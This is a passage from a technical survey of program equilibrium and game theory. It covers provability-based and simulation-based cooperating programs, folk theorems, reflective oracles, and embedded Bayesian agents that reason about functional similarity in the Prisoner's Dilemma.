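The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Any other program gets at most 0.3 against CliqueBot, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium and get 0.7 each. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz extended the idea to a folk theorem. By this theorem, players can achieve any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it.

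These equilibria break easily. If someone rewrites CliqueBot with different spacing, the new version and the old one defect against each other, although they do the same thing in every other respect. Levine describes a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever. Löb's theorem, which kept the agent off the bridge in Troll Bridge, here makes them cooperate:

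1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates. S is then true.
3. Arithmetic can verify step 2, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements about what the programs do. It may search forever, but Andrew Critch devised a version that looks only at proofs up to a given length and then stops. Two copies of this version cooperate if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of this kind of cooperation by computer. According to Levine, it is still an open problem how large the limit has to be for a particular pair of programs. In practice, it may also be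 impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network.

Running the other program can be easier than proving things about it. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating anything. Each program earlier in the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects would earn 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 against this program, less than the 0.7 it could get by cooperating.

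The method fails with three players if each program simulates both of the others, because the simulations multiply. With ε = 0.05, the process has at most about a 5% chance of ever finishing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program work out its position in an imaginary repeated game. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with the start of the sequence removed, which places them in earlier rounds, and then responds to the history it has observed.

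The programs finish with probability 1, because each one simulates only rounds earlier than its own. They need to store results they have already computed, since their expected running time would otherwise be infinite for small ε. A simulated program cannot detect that it is a simulation, just as a player in a real repeated game may not know which round is the last. The programs therefore bring the threat of future punishment into a game played only once.

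Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for the case where these programs share their random numbers. The programs can then sustain every achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than its minimax payoff. If each program has its own random numbers, they cannot sustain some of those payoffs.

Their main example has three pirates with 30 pieces of gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

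Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and all simulations of it within one program make the same choice. Each of the other programs detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, and even the best punishment leaves it with about 10.66, more than it gets by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that use the others' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game. The proof excludes programs that punish others by refusing to finish. Theorem 5 uses a shared random draw for a similar purpose, to make sure that punishment comes in the right round.

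Running more simulations sometimes helps. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. The money doubles on the way, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability q, and player 1's program sends the money only if a simulation of player 2 turns out fair. Player 2 then expects

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which is 2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with 2 for always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the factor (1 − q) becomes (1 − q)². Player 2 can then never expect more than 2, so being fair is a best response.

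The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above doesn't need such refinements, because each player's reward is the sum of a part that depends only on its own move and a part that depends only on the other's. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness. But program equilibrium, like Theorem 5, doesn't determine which of the many possible outcomes the players will reach. For example, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The programs also don't learn, so their designers must choose a suitable pair in advance.

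### Bayesian players and reflective oracles

Bayesian players can learn about each other without seeing any source code. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium of a known repeated game, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth, which here means that they give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

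The condition is hard to satisfy because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. Suppose player 1 considers a certain set of strategies for player 2. Player 1's best response may be a strategy that player 2 has not considered. If player 2 takes it into account, player 2's best response may change to one that player 1 has not considered, and so on.

A small set of strategies can avoid this. In an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, each strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until someone else defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy never defects first. If a player thinks the other will probably start defecting in round 10, the best response may be to start in round 9, which is also in the set. Depending on their initial beliefs, the players may cooperate forever, or one may defect early because it expects the other to.

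*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a much larger set. It contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to all reasonable beliefs about the set itself. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. For example, a program can use the oracle to check whether its opponent's probability of cooperating is above or below 0.6. If the probability is exactly 0.6, the oracle may answer at random.

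The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to cooperate than defect, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are permitted. The Simplified Adversarial Offer has the same structure. A reflective oracle handles it by making the agent's choice random, whereas a BRIA can choose deterministically.

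Wyeth and colleagues show that Bayesian players using these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium of a known repeated game. If the players don't know the game either, they can use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were true. With Thompson sampling, the probability that each player is making a nearly best response approaches 1 in any computable game.

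No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the right ones, but there is no way to know how close they are at any point. A BRIA takes far less computation. But the Bayesian results specify an equilibrium among players who value the future, which no published theorem about BRIAs does.

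In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium may or may not be cooperative. Players who care enough about later rounds can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. If only the present round counts, these players always defect, because they treat their move as independent of the other's.

### Agents that predict themselves as well

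Meulemans and colleagues drop that assumption of independence. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so considering an action can change what they expect other agents to do at the same moment. Everitt, Leike and Hutter had earlier formalised this evidential way of choosing for sequences of decisions.

Suppose an agent considers four possibilities for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives probability 0.4 to both agents cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the two cases in which they differ. (The numbers are an illustration.) Given that it cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Given that it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.2. Its expected rewards are therefore

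- 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for cooperating,
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 for defecting.

The agent cooperates. An agent that ignores the connection expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it does, so it expects a payoff of 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting. In general, an embedded agent that cares only about this round cooperates if doing so raises its probability that the other cooperates by more than 3/7. With an exact copy, cooperating raises that probability from 0 to 1.

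Meulemans and colleagues call such connections functional similarities. They can arise because two agents were built from the same model, or because they found similar solutions to similar problems. To measure the similarity between an agent's policy π and its environment ν, they compare the probability of the pair with what it would be if the two were independent:

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν))].

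Here w is the agent's initial probability. If this quantity is 0 for every pair, embedded agents behave exactly like ordinary Bayesian ones. It is not always 0 under a prior that favours simple universes, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents. The agents therefore have a principled reason to expect some similarity, but the similarity may not exceed 3/7 in a particular game.

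The agents don't need each other's source code, but they need a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues show how to provide with reflective oracles. They also prove that a "reflective universal inductor" exists as an alternative, and that it can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor. Both constructions describe idealised agents that consider all computable universes, so they serve as a standard for practical systems rather than as programs to run.

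In repeated games where the players know the rewards and see each other's moves, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Two copies of an agent can therefore cooperate, unlike ordinary Bayesian players who care only about the present round. Under further conditions, the agents also converge to an equilibrium based on their actual similarity.

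Without those conditions, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem. An agent may always cooperate because it expects that if it defected, the other agent would too, even though the other would have cooperated. Nothing that happens while both cooperate will correct this belief. A BRIA would have to keep testing "defect, promise 1", and could continue to cooperate only if those tests kept failing.
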